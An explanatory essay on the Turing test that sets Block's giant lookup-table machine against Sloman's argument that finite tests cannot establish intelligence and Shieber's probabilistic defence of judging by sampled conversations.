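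Sloman's table covers only some cases, like a courier's list of the 10,000 boards of one working life. His criticism doesn't apply to Block's machine, which has a reply for every possible message within its hour, like the full list of 1.1 trillion boards. Block asks whether a system with all the right responses could still lack intelligence, while Sloman asks how anyone could know that a system has them. Sloman answers that no finite set of tests can establish this. Moore had proved a similar result for machines with an unknown number of states.

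Sloman thinks less rigid programs also have this weakness, but to a lesser degree. Language models that have memorised the answers to well-known mathematics problems are a recent example, because their scores on those problems don't show how well they would do on new ones.

Sloman thinks reliability is part of what we mean when we attribute a mind to something. We expect friends, colleagues and even enemies to behave coherently in situations that haven't arisen yet. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had recommended treating a machine as if it had beliefs and goals whenever this makes its behaviour easier to predict. Sloman considers this risky if the only evidence is past behaviour. He recommends examining the machine's design to find out why it has succeeded so far.

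### What a judge can find out

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but defends the Turing test as evidence of intelligence. He considers whether intelligence is like a cold, whose symptoms someone can fake without having the germ, or like fluency in Italian, which nobody can fake through an hour of perfect conversation. Block's machine seems to show that intelligence is more like the cold, so Shieber asks whether a judge could ever mistake such a machine for a thinker.

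Sampled conversations can make it overwhelmingly likely that a machine could handle others, though they can't prove it. If the judge samples 1,000 conversations instead of 100, Shieber's limit on the chance that a machine with poor coverage fools the judge falls from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 10²⁷. If each conversation lasts at least a minute, any table of whole conversations that could fit into the universe has poor coverage. A judge can therefore be practically certain that a successful machine has a general capacity that doesn't come from such a table.

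This meets much of Sloman's concern about finite tests, although a good average can still hide failures on rare questions.

The judge also has to conduct the test properly. Shieber points out that a transcript won't convince anyone else, because the judge might have asked only questions that the machine's makers had prepared for. A machine could also pass by relaying the questions to someone else, as in the trick with the two grandmasters. Computer scientists call a version of this the "mafia fraud", in which an impostor passes an identity check by forwarding every question to the person he is impersonating.

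Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have proved that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence. To conclude that a machine is intelligent because it is not a giant table, one has to assume that every compact system that can pass the test is intelligent. Block had already suggested a possible exception, a robot whose computer uses a description of your psychological mechanisms to work out what you would say. The computer wouldn't need exponentially more storage for longer conversations, yet Block doubted that manipulating descriptions of your thinking would itself be thinking. According to Shieber, Block later said that this went too far.

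A compact reactive rule would be a harder case. Block's simulator goes through descriptions of the steps in a person's thinking, whereas a reactive rule might reach the same replies without any such steps. To tell the two apart, the judge would have to look inside the system, as Sloman recommends.

Sloman also describes what a system that understands a language typically does, which partly specifies the "richness" that Block left vague. Such a system builds complex symbols out of simpler ones and interprets them by their structure. It draws inferences, detects conflicts between stored descriptions, and extends its language when it encounters something it can't describe. It can also use symbols to state its goals and to represent possibilities when it plans. Sloman argues that even ordinary computers meet some of these conditions, because their symbols refer to locations and actions inside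 the machine. A table that matches whole conversations as strings meets hardly any of them.

A reactive system with memory and chains of internal reactions could meet more of the conditions than the table does, but by definition it could not represent possibilities in order to plan. Sloman doesn't think any single condition separates systems that really understand from those that don't. On his account, a purely reactive human would share some features of human understanding and lack others, and a dispute about whether it really understood would be about definitions. People would still have to decide how to treat it, which Sloman regards as an ethical question.
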